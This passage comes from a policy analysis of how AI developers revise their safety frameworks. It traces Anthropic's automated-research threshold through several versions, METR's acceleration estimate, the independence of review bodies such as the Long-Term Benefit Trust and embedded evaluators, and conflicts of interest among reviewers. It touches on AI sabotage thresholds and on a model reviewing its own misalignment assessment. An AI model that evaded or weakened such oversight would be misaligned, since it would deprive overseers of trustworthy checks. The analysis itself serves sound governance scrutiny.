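The coding has weaknesses too. Language models did the first pass and all the reliability checks, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who wrote the codebook and settled the disputes. All the models were versions of Claude, and the policy of its developer, Anthropic, accounts for two of the twelve pairs. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty items, they agreed closely on which changes were material. But their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether changes were announced or partly announced, which affects the 64% much more than the 30%. On that sample, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%. Counting by section of a document instead of by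 commitment lowers the strict rate for the full set to 49%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but in every version of the count, readers have to discover a large share of the changes themselves.

The law already requires developers to explain their revisions. According to Zhu, a large developer that materially changes its framework must, under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Zhu argues that a general description satisfies both sets of rules. The strict rate was 60% for revisions completed before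 the Californian act took effect in January 2026 and 67% for those completed afterwards. The sample, three pairs before and five after, is too small to show much about the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A *redline*, a copy that marks every edit, meets most of this requirement. For Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's prose explanations failed to identify two of them under the strict standard. But for two changes, readers of the redline still had to work out for themselves whether a model would now cross the threshold sooner or later.

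### One threshold through eight versions

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard that can be. The company added it in October 2024 and has revised it repeatedly since. The table follows the changelog up to the current version, 3.4.

| Version | Threshold for automated AI research | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development | An argument that a model is far enough from the thresholds replaces tests fixed in advance |
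| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None listed | The security standard excludes sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Full rewrite of the policy |
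| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Anthropic states that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None listed | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews |
| 3.3, May 2026 | None listed | New wording for novel weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress that AI merely keeps from slowing does not count | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

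The 2026 rewrite replaced a threshold based on what a model can do, "entry-level research". By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models could do such research, and two weeks after saying so, it published version 3.0. The current policy has no threshold for entry-level work, but has one for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage. This threshold covers much of the same danger and may be stricter than the old one, because it applies as soon as such sabotage is plausible. However, it requires less of Anthropic once it applies. The old level required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Under the new threshold, Anthropic promises to describe the risk in its reports, and only recommends that developers in general make "a strong argument" against sabotage.

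There are now two ways to cross the remaining research threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company as a whole can also cross it through "dramatic acceleration", which means that the rate of progress has doubled or is expected to double, and that automation plausibly explains a large part of the increase. The trend must also look likely to speed up further.

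Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the result is an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9).

In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) published one author's guess that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. By that estimate, the April clarification would be a large relaxation, from 2x to roughly 3.5x, for readers who had taken the trigger in version 3.0 to refer to productivity, but no change for those who had taken it to refer to progress. On its website, Anthropic called the edit a minor update that did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it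 acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

July's edit also clarified how the threshold treats AI tools that only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect that. The change fits the threshold's purpose, but it also excludes a case that some readers would have counted, and it took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the models in the August risk report. The published documents give no evidence that Anthropic made the change to get a particular result, but a reviewer would still want to know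 whether the July models would have crossed the threshold under the April wording.

### METR's estimate and Anthropic's announcement

METR's November assessment tested the pace of progress directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

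The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, published by the research group Epoch, that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline of ninefold a year, that interval would mean a yearly scaleup of between 27-fold and 470-fold. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by a value anywhere from 1.3 to 3, but it reached that broader range by judgement rather than calculation.

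Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so an outsider who sees only public models will underestimate the pace.

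METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would easily satisfy the requirement that automation plausibly explain much of it. The baseline is harder to settle. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress the company achieved without much help from AI. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI. If that faster period belongs in the baseline, the current pace is a smaller multiple of it, so whether the company crossed a threshold in 2026 can depend on what caused its progress in 2025.

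People with access to similar evidence reached different conclusions. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. In November, after reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed" (quoted by Mowshowitz). These views concern different dates, so both could be right.

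Five days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced the determination and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

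Anthropic could base this announcement on forecasts because its policy covers a doubling that it observes or expects. Zinner defends that wording, arguing that benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waited for proof would always act late. Including expected doublings serves the same purpose as setting an action limit below the threshold. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish, and the filing does not specify which models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

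### Why Anthropic loosened the consequences

Crossing the threshold in November 2026 committed Anthropic to less than crossing a threshold would have a year earlier. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place and run a follow-up assessment. If it couldn't do so immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. Since version 3.0, GovAI explains, Anthropic commits at the automated research threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. These include ambitious security research, and logging all critical AI development work so that AI systems can search the logs for threats. Anthropic describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments".

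Crossing the threshold still has some firm effects. If a risk report covers a model above the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one external reviewer must see the private version. Anthropic has also promised to delay development as needed if it has such a model, has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

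Anthropic gives two reasons for rewriting its policy. The first is that the science is too immature to set tests and safeguards in advance, which could support a correction. The second is competition. Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe.

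The competition argument is that people should accept more risk from one company in the hope of less risk overall. For Anthropic's own models, this is an argument for relaxing a threshold, not for correcting it through better measurement. It may be right, but that depends on whether rivals really would carry on and whether Anthropic's continued presence at the frontier makes them safer. No capability test can answer either question. The argument also has no obvious stopping point, since a company could use it to justify almost any level of risk as long as a competitor was worse.

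Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening promises that had applied regardless of what others did, but it was less open about the details. Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 26 added one and four strengthened one. Under the strict standard, a reader of Anthropic's explanation could not have identified 58 of the 86, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 was the largest of Anthropic's revisions, and the company published no redline for it.

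Mowshowitz replies that these policies were meant to commit a company in advance to a specific response if a specific thing happened. A developer in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why its case shouldn't count, so it should honour the threshold even when that seems silly and has real downsides. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. Mowshowitz also expects a company to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it is technically below it. Anthropic's precautions with Mythos 5.1, which it judged to be below CB-2, fit this second prediction. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made mostly sensible release decisions so far.

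Anthropic loosened its promises in February, when by its own account the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". This counts in its favour, because changing a rule ahead of time is better than changing it when a finished model is waiting for release. Mowshowitz would allow loosening a rule on good evidence but wants a much higher bar for such changes, especially when a decision is pending.

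## How review bodies are constituted and what makes them independent

A stricter standard for loosening thresholds works only if someone other than the developer decides whether a revision meets it. Several bodies already review what AI developers do, and the companies call many of them independent. One way to test that claim is to ask what the developer could do if a body were about to reach a conclusion the developer disliked. It might be able to replace the members, wait for their terms to end, leave them short of staff, withhold evidence or stop them from publishing. Written rules usually determine whether it can do each of these things, so outsiders can check them one by one.

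### The parts of independence

The power to remove members matters more to a review body's independence than the power to appoint them. A reviewer chosen by the chief executive may still reach unwelcome conclusions, but a chief executive who can also dismiss the reviewer can do so in response. Rules on removal are also harder to find, because companies announce appointments but seldom explain how they could end them.

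Length of term also affects independence, because a member who needs the company's agreement to serve another year has a reason not to annoy it. Short terms can leave a board with few members who remember earlier thresholds, which is a problem when thresholds change quickly. Someone who began reviewing Anthropic's policy in March 2026 would never have applied the old threshold for automating entry-level research, and might not know what the company gave up by dropping it.

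A board also needs its own staff and budget. Checking whether a developer has understated its measurement error, for instance, takes detailed technical work. Members who meet a few times a year without staff will mostly read the developer's own summaries.

Access to evidence means access to raw results, unreleased models and the employees who ran the tests. Without access to Anthropic's unreleased models, METR would have underestimated the company's acceleration.

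If a developer can veto a reviewer's report, the reviewer can persuade only the developer. A right to redact is weaker than a veto. Even a right to delay publication by a few weeks can mean that a warning about a model comes out after the model's release, because AI companies release new models every few months.

A body can do well on all of these and still have no power. Most of the bodies below check whether a company has followed its rules or reasoned well about a risk, and very few can influence where the thresholds are set.

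### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. Anthropic itself added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to that legal form. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect some of the directors. At first they could elect one of five. The number was to rise to two and then three as the company reached milestones that Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as based on time and funding.

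Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to prepare for the sale, the trust can elect and remove directors who together make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. The trust has no general vote on other matters and no claim on profits. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other questions, including the election of the remaining directors.

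A group that controls most of a board's seats may not have a majority of its directors if some seats are vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), lists the directors in early October, under the rules that applied before the sale. The board had seven seats. Stockholders had filled their three, two of them with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. The trust had four seats but only three directors, because it had not replaced one who resigned in May. If the two groups had split three to three over a revised threshold, the chief executive, who is also one of the two people who propose revisions, would normally have broken the tie.

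Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors in consultation with the company (Anthropic, 2026). So Anthropic can influence who becomes a trustee, but on the published terms it can't remove one by declining to renew an appointment. The rules on removal are harder to check because the trust agreement was not public in early October. Neither was a separate voting agreement that, loops suggests, might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

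Four of the five seats on Anthropic's trust were filled in late October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees as Bernanke; Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government. None holds equity in Anthropic. None is known mainly for testing AI models, and at least two also run other organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

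That would matter less if the trustees had technical staff, but Anthropic's policy doesn't give them any, or a budget. The company must brief the trustees regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses, and it sends them each risk report along with employees' criticisms of it. They receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. According to loops, the company must also notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

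The trustees have commented publicly in the closing section of the *Public Benefit Report*, which Anthropic (2026) plans to issue every year. But the company publishes that report, and an annual commentary is too infrequent to keep up with thresholds that changed several times between February and July.

The board votes on changes to the thresholds, and the trust has a right to be consulted. The trust's main influence comes from electing most of the directors. It can't instruct them, and they have the same duty as the other directors to balance stockholders' interests against the public purpose, but it can replace them if they approve looser thresholds. Replacing directors might suit an open attempt to abandon the safety policy, but it is a drastic response to a change of wording. It is hard to imagine trustees doing so over the July 2026 edit about AI that merely offsets a slowdown, even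 if they thought the edit was a mistake.

The trust's powers over external review, which it gained in April 2026, are better suited to disputes of that size. They also partly make up for the missing staff, since the trust can have outsiders examine all or part of a risk report. The policy provides for "a public or private external review" at the trust's request but does not specify who decides whether the review is public.

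### External reviewers under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic describes external review as an experiment, since there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. The company must arrange an external review of a "significantly redacted" report on "highly capable" models, even if the trust doesn't ask for one.

Different people control the two conditions. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust judges that it does, so the executives can't block a review just by judging the redactions minor. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, meaning that the model has crossed the threshold for automated research. Its November announcement rested partly on expectations of future models, so it is unclear whether any current model would count. This will matter soon, because Anthropic promises a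 risk report every three to six months. The last one came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027.

Reviewers must have significant experience of evaluating dangerous capabilities and know how such evaluations can mislead. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose incentives favour candour, so it would avoid, for example, a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers cannot have financial interests in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. The company chooses reviewers in consultation with the board. The trust can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company, but it has no right to nominate one.

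The timing limits what a review can achieve. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the executives have decided what happens to the models. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this, but the review would still follow the executives' decision.

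Reviewers have broad access to the report itself. Anthropic can withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to preserve its legal rights, and it can't remove a passage merely because it is sensitive. Since July, the policy has explicitly allowed several reviewers to divide a report between them, provided that at least one of them sees each section. Dividing the work makes sense because a virologist, for example, may know little about misalignment. But the case for a revision can draw on several sections, so it's possible that no single reviewer would see all of it.

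In their public findings, reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is. They state where they disagree and what would reduce the risk further. Reviewers also judge the redactions in the public version, including whether any of the removed material bears on their disagreements. They may not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

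These terms are strong for a review of a risk report but much weaker for a review of a threshold, because the policy doesn't require Anthropic to send proposed changes to outside reviewers. Reviewers can comment on a change afterwards if it appears in a report. Anthropic's August report described policy changes, including new wording on automated research and on novel weapons, and both of these had taken effect by the time the report was published.

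Within Anthropic, much depends on one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions about models and handles reports of violations. Employees can also report a violation to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report and could object if the public version hid too much. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These measures make it more likely that bad news will come out, but they depend on employees being willing to challenge the company. The August report also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, which is not independent because Claude is the model family being assessed.

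### OpenAI's committee and Google DeepMind's councils

OpenAI divides the work between two bodies. The Safety Advisory Group consists of senior employees. Under the company's first safety framework, from December 2023, OpenAI's leadership appointed the members and the chair to one-year terms. The group examines the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it also reviews proposed changes to the framework, including changes to the thresholds, and makes a recommendation that leadership can accept or reject.

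OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. That September, Altman left the committee, and the company designated it an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The 2025 framework allows the committee to demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

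OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, leaving a nonprofit foundation in control of a company that can raise money from investors. Delaware's attorney general, who had the power to object, announced the terms for allowing the reorganisation. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would belong to the foundation, and its chair would not sit on the company's board. The committee could require extra safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release."

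That last power is unusual because it lets the committee be stricter than the thresholds without rewriting them. If a test understates what a model can do, the committee can act at once and set a new action limit later. It could not use the same power to let through a model that the thresholds would stop, which is appropriate given how immature the tests are. The committee's weak point is its membership. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so the same people were responsible for both running the business and overseeing it.

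Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework named three that might approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, was also to review periodically how the framework was being implemented. The published text gives the councils these roles in applying the framework, but no explicit power to revise a threshold. The councils may well improve Google's decisions, but because Google appoints their members and controls what they can publish, they can't assure outsiders that a change such as the removal of "2x" from the automated-research threshold left the tolerated risk unchanged.

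### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to get only brief access, as METR did with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The following month, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks on behalf of a regulator. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

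METR's access resembles a bank examiner's more than its position does, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there. Independence also depends heavily on who decides whether a redaction is narrow. Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence from METR's November assessment, but METR was free to tell readers so. An evaluator should probably insist on at least that freedom, because readers who don't know that important evidence is missing will trust the conclusion too much.

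In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study what goes on inside AI models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

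An agreed scope gives OpenAI some influence over which questions the assessors ask. An assessor engaged to study deception might notice a problem with a biological test and have no right to follow it up. But four organisations can disagree with each other in public, and a company would find it hard to dismiss a criticism that several of them shared. METR works with both companies, so it can compare their practices, but a flaw in its methods could mislead people about two leading developers at once.

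Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's share filing to mean that embedding evaluators was the only part of its plan to slow AI development that the company would carry out on its own, and that everything else depended on the rest of the industry. If that is right, embedded evaluators are the form of outside scrutiny most likely to last without a law requiring it, though they have no vote on thresholds at either company.

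The table applies the same checks to each body, using the most recent published terms described above.

| Body | Who chooses members, and for how long | Staff and budget | Access to evidence | Publication | Role in setting thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic; one year | None under the policy | Briefings and risk reports | Annual commentary; can request an outside review | Consulted; elects most of the directors who vote |
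| Anthropic's external reviewers | Anthropic, with the trust's approval; one review at a time | Their own | Almost the whole risk report, or sections of it | Free, except for confidential details | None |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Drawn from the foundation's directors; no fixed term announced | Relies on the company and outside experts | Can demand reports | Mainly through OpenAI | Can be stricter than the thresholds |
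| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership; one year | OpenAI's | Internal test results | Through OpenAI | Recommends changes |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google; no terms published | Google's | Internal | Through Google | Apply the framework |
| METR at Anthropic | By agreement with Anthropic | Its own | Like an employee's, for six people | No veto; narrow redactions | None |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | By agreement with OpenAI | Their own | Within an agreed scope | Independent; OpenAI can redact and request delays | None |

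The organisations with their own staff and the most freedom to publish have no role in setting thresholds. The bodies that do have a role either belong to the company or depend on it for most of their information. The trust comes closest to combining independent review with a role in setting thresholds, because it can send a question to an outside reviewer and use the answer when it is consulted on the policy. It would have to request the review well before a change was due, since the policy lets Anthropic publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

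### Auditors under the White House accord

The American government has now set dates for outside checks at more companies. On 29 September 2026, AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The accord concerns AI in general, which the administration calls "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

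On this timetable the companies will choose their auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. An auditor who starts in January will at first have to use each company's own rules, and could report that a developer had followed a threshold that was far too loose. The companies will also be hiring their own auditors. Anthropic's policy at least requires the trust to approve external reviewers, and the other five companies could do something similar by letting directors who don't work for the company choose the auditor. The deadlines do have the merit of applying to Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as well as to the three developers whose frameworks have attracted the most scrutiny.

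### Can a company undo what it created?

Critics of the trust object that Anthropic created it and can undo it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points to a provision that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The essay also notes that the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, can act to enforce the trust agreement. If investors can rewrite the trustees' powers, the trustees may avoid using those powers in ways that would provoke the investors.

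The sale of shares has changed who might overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders do so if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Lichtenberg explains that the founders' special share will disappear once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share is gone, but for now the trust is weakest against the founders, whose decisions it most needs to check.

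The trust's designers defended the override as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". This is reasonable, because trustees who elect their own successors answer to nobody, and somebody would have to be able to stop them if they began to make foolish or self-serving decisions. Public regulators are vulnerable in a similar way, since a legislature can abolish a regulator that it created. Bodies differ in how difficult they would be to abolish and whether outsiders would know in advance.

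The bodies differ widely by that standard. Google could reorganise its councils by an internal decision. Anthropic or OpenAI could decline to continue an agreement with an evaluator, although the evaluator would be free to tell people. The trust's right to request outside reviews exists only in Anthropic's policy, so the board could remove it after consulting the trust, but would have to record the change in the public changelog. The trust's right to elect directors is much safer. When loops read the company's certificate of incorporation in October, it gave stockholders no way to override the trust, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. Any override therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. OpenAI's committee is protected differently. Its powers are among the terms on which a state attorney general let the company reorganise,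 so OpenAI would risk a dispute with the state if it quietly dropped them.

A developer could make its review body harder to undo by copying the stronger of these arrangements. Anthropic could move the trust's review rights from the policy into the certificate of incorporation, which already contains the trust's right to elect directors. It could also require several weeks' public notice before any change to a reviewer's powers, giving the trustees time to object or replace directors while the reviewer was still in place. It could publish the trust agreement, as loops urged in October, so that outsiders could see how large a stockholder majority is needed to overrule the trustees.

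## Conflicts of interest and industry funding

A developer may still influence a reviewer it can't dismiss if the reviewer owns its shares or hopes to work for it. A person has a *conflict of interest* when they must judge a question on behalf of others and have a personal stake in the answer. The term describes the person's position rather than their conduct, so a reviewer with shares in Anthropic has a conflict even if all their judgements are fair.

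The calculation behind a threshold shows what a personal stake can do. An impartial member wants safeguards once the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds R / (R + M), where R is the harm of a needless restriction and M is the harm of a missed danger. Suppose that restricting the model would also cost one member money, and that the member gives this loss a weight of k. The member bears the loss whether or not the model is dangerous, so they will want safeguards only when the chance of danger exceeds

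p = (R + k) / (R + M)

Suppose missing a real danger does 19 times as much harm as a needless restriction. An impartial board member then votes to restrict once the probability of danger reaches 5%. A member who would lose from the restriction, and who gives that loss the same weight as a needless restriction, waits for 10%. A member with shares in a rival may gain from the restriction, and if they give that gain half as much weight, they vote to restrict at 2.5%. Outsiders can't tell these votes from those of impartial members who weigh the harms differently. Rules on conflicts therefore mostly deal with what people own and whom they work for, and don't try to measure bias.

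### Where conflicts come from

The easiest conflicts to spot are owning shares in a developer and being paid by one. A board member who owns shares has an interest in nearly every decision, because a ruling on a rival can also move the share price. A member who consults for a developer has a narrower interest in keeping that client happy.

Research grants usually go to a university or nonprofit, but a researcher's job may depend on them. In AI, a grant can also be free computing or early access to a model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies give access at their discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. METR took no money for its November assessment of Anthropic, but even an unpaid evaluator may need the developer's goodwill to keep working.

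A reviewer on a public salary can be influenced by the hope of a job in industry before any company makes an offer, and that hope leaves no written record. Such jobs can pay very well. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) uses roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a high-quality AI engineer. Mark Thomas is a Harvard Law School graduate who wants a body for AI similar to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

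Ties to a rival can make a reviewer too strict. Someone on leave from Google might welcome a ruling that delays an OpenAI model. But the same person might prefer a looser threshold when it binds both companies.

Commitment to a published position can be a conflict of interest even though it involves no money. A researcher who has argued for years that a threshold is too loose would find it embarrassing to vote to raise it. But experts tend to have opinions about their subject, and excluding everyone with a view would leave a board of people who had not thought about the question. It seems fairer to ask whether a candidate has ever changed their mind in response to new evidence.

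### Remedies and their costs

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it excludes no one from serving. In November 2026, *Fortune* published Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, an essay about a loophole in the White House accord on AI. An accompanying note disclosed that Desai's firm provides the kind of AI assurance services the essay discusses. Readers know that the firm could gain from demand for such services, but they still have to work out whether the argument is right. A board member's colleagues and the public face the same difficulty when they read the member's list of shareholdings.

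*Recusal* is a member's withdrawal from a decision in which the member has an interest. It works well when the question concerns one company, and the board keeps the member's knowledge for other cases. It works badly for a threshold that applies to every developer, because any member with a tie to any developer would have to withdraw. The member who withdraws is also often the one who knows most about the case.

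A ban keeps people with certain ties off the board. It is easy to enforce and explain, but it deprives the board of expertise. A *cooling-off period* is a temporary ban. If it comes before an appointment, the candidate's knowledge becomes outdated while they wait, and two years is a long time in a field whose tests can saturate within months. If it comes after a member's term, it delays their return to the industry. By Thomas's benchmark, a one-year wait could cost a technical member about $1 million in pay. The board would have to compensate members for that loss or recruit people who don't want industry jobs.

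*Divestment* means selling the shares that cause the conflict. It lets a former employee serve on the board, but the member may owe tax on the sale and gives up any later rise in the share price. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public should eventually make divestment simpler for people who hold its stock. Divestment does not remove conflicts that come from friendships at the company or hopes of returning to it.

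With *pooled funding*, several developers pay into a common fund that pays the reviewers, so no single company can punish a reviewer by withholding money. But all the developers would save money if an action limit rose, and pooling does not protect reviewers from pressure that every developer applies.

Under *random assignment*, a draw from an approved list decides who reviews each case. Suppose that two of ten approved reviewers are lenient. A developer that can choose will hire one of those two every time, while a draw will select one of them 20% of the time. A draw also removes the reward for becoming lenient, which probably matters more. However, everyone on the list must be competent, hold any security clearance the work requires and be able to learn an unfamiliar system quickly. If only three people can judge a virology test, a developer can cultivate all three. Frequent draws also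 keep evaluators from gaining the familiarity that comes from working inside a company for months.

### When a ban removes the experts

An invented case shows how quickly these costs add up. A board with seven seats must decide whether a better virology test justifies raising an action limit. In the whole country, forty people have designed or run such tests:

| Tie | People |
|---|---|
| Work for an AI developer | 14 |
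| Left a developer in the past three years (five of them still own shares) | 8 |
| Work at a university or nonprofit that takes developers' grants or free computing | 9 |
| Have no financial tie but have campaigned for tighter or looser limits | 5 |
| None of these | 4 |

If the board bans all industry ties, it excludes 90% of the specialists, and the four who remain are too few to fill its seats. If it instead bars only current employees, requires the five shareholders to sell their shares and has everyone else disclose their ties, it can choose from up to 26 candidates.

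A seven-member board might consist of two people with no ties, two campaigners, two former employees of different developers and one grant-holder. When the board considers a single company's model, one or two members will usually have to withdraw, leaving at least five to vote. When it considers an action limit for the whole industry, all three members with past or present financial ties should withdraw, leaving four voters, two of them campaigners.

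The board could avoid this problem by separating the technical question from the choice about values. People who understand such tests should judge whether the test's standard error has really fallen from 10 to 4, and those with ties can give evidence without voting. Whether to tolerate a 5% chance of missing a dangerous model is a choice about values, which people from outside the field, with no ties to it, can make as well as a virologist can. A witness who understates the error will still loosen the limit without anyone having voted for more risk, so the board should have someone with no stake in the result repeat the measurement.

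*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its original choice to head the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), because he had once worked for Anthropic. CAISI is the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Chris Fall, who got the post, resigned after about three months without giving a reason. A review board should publish its eligibility rules before it considers any candidates, because people may suspect a political motive if a candidate's past employer becomes an objection only after the candidate has been chosen.

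### A regulator that its industry pays for

Rules for individual members don't settle who should fund the body itself. In 2026 several proposals used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private body funded by an industry to write and enforce rules for that industry, usually under a government supervisor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

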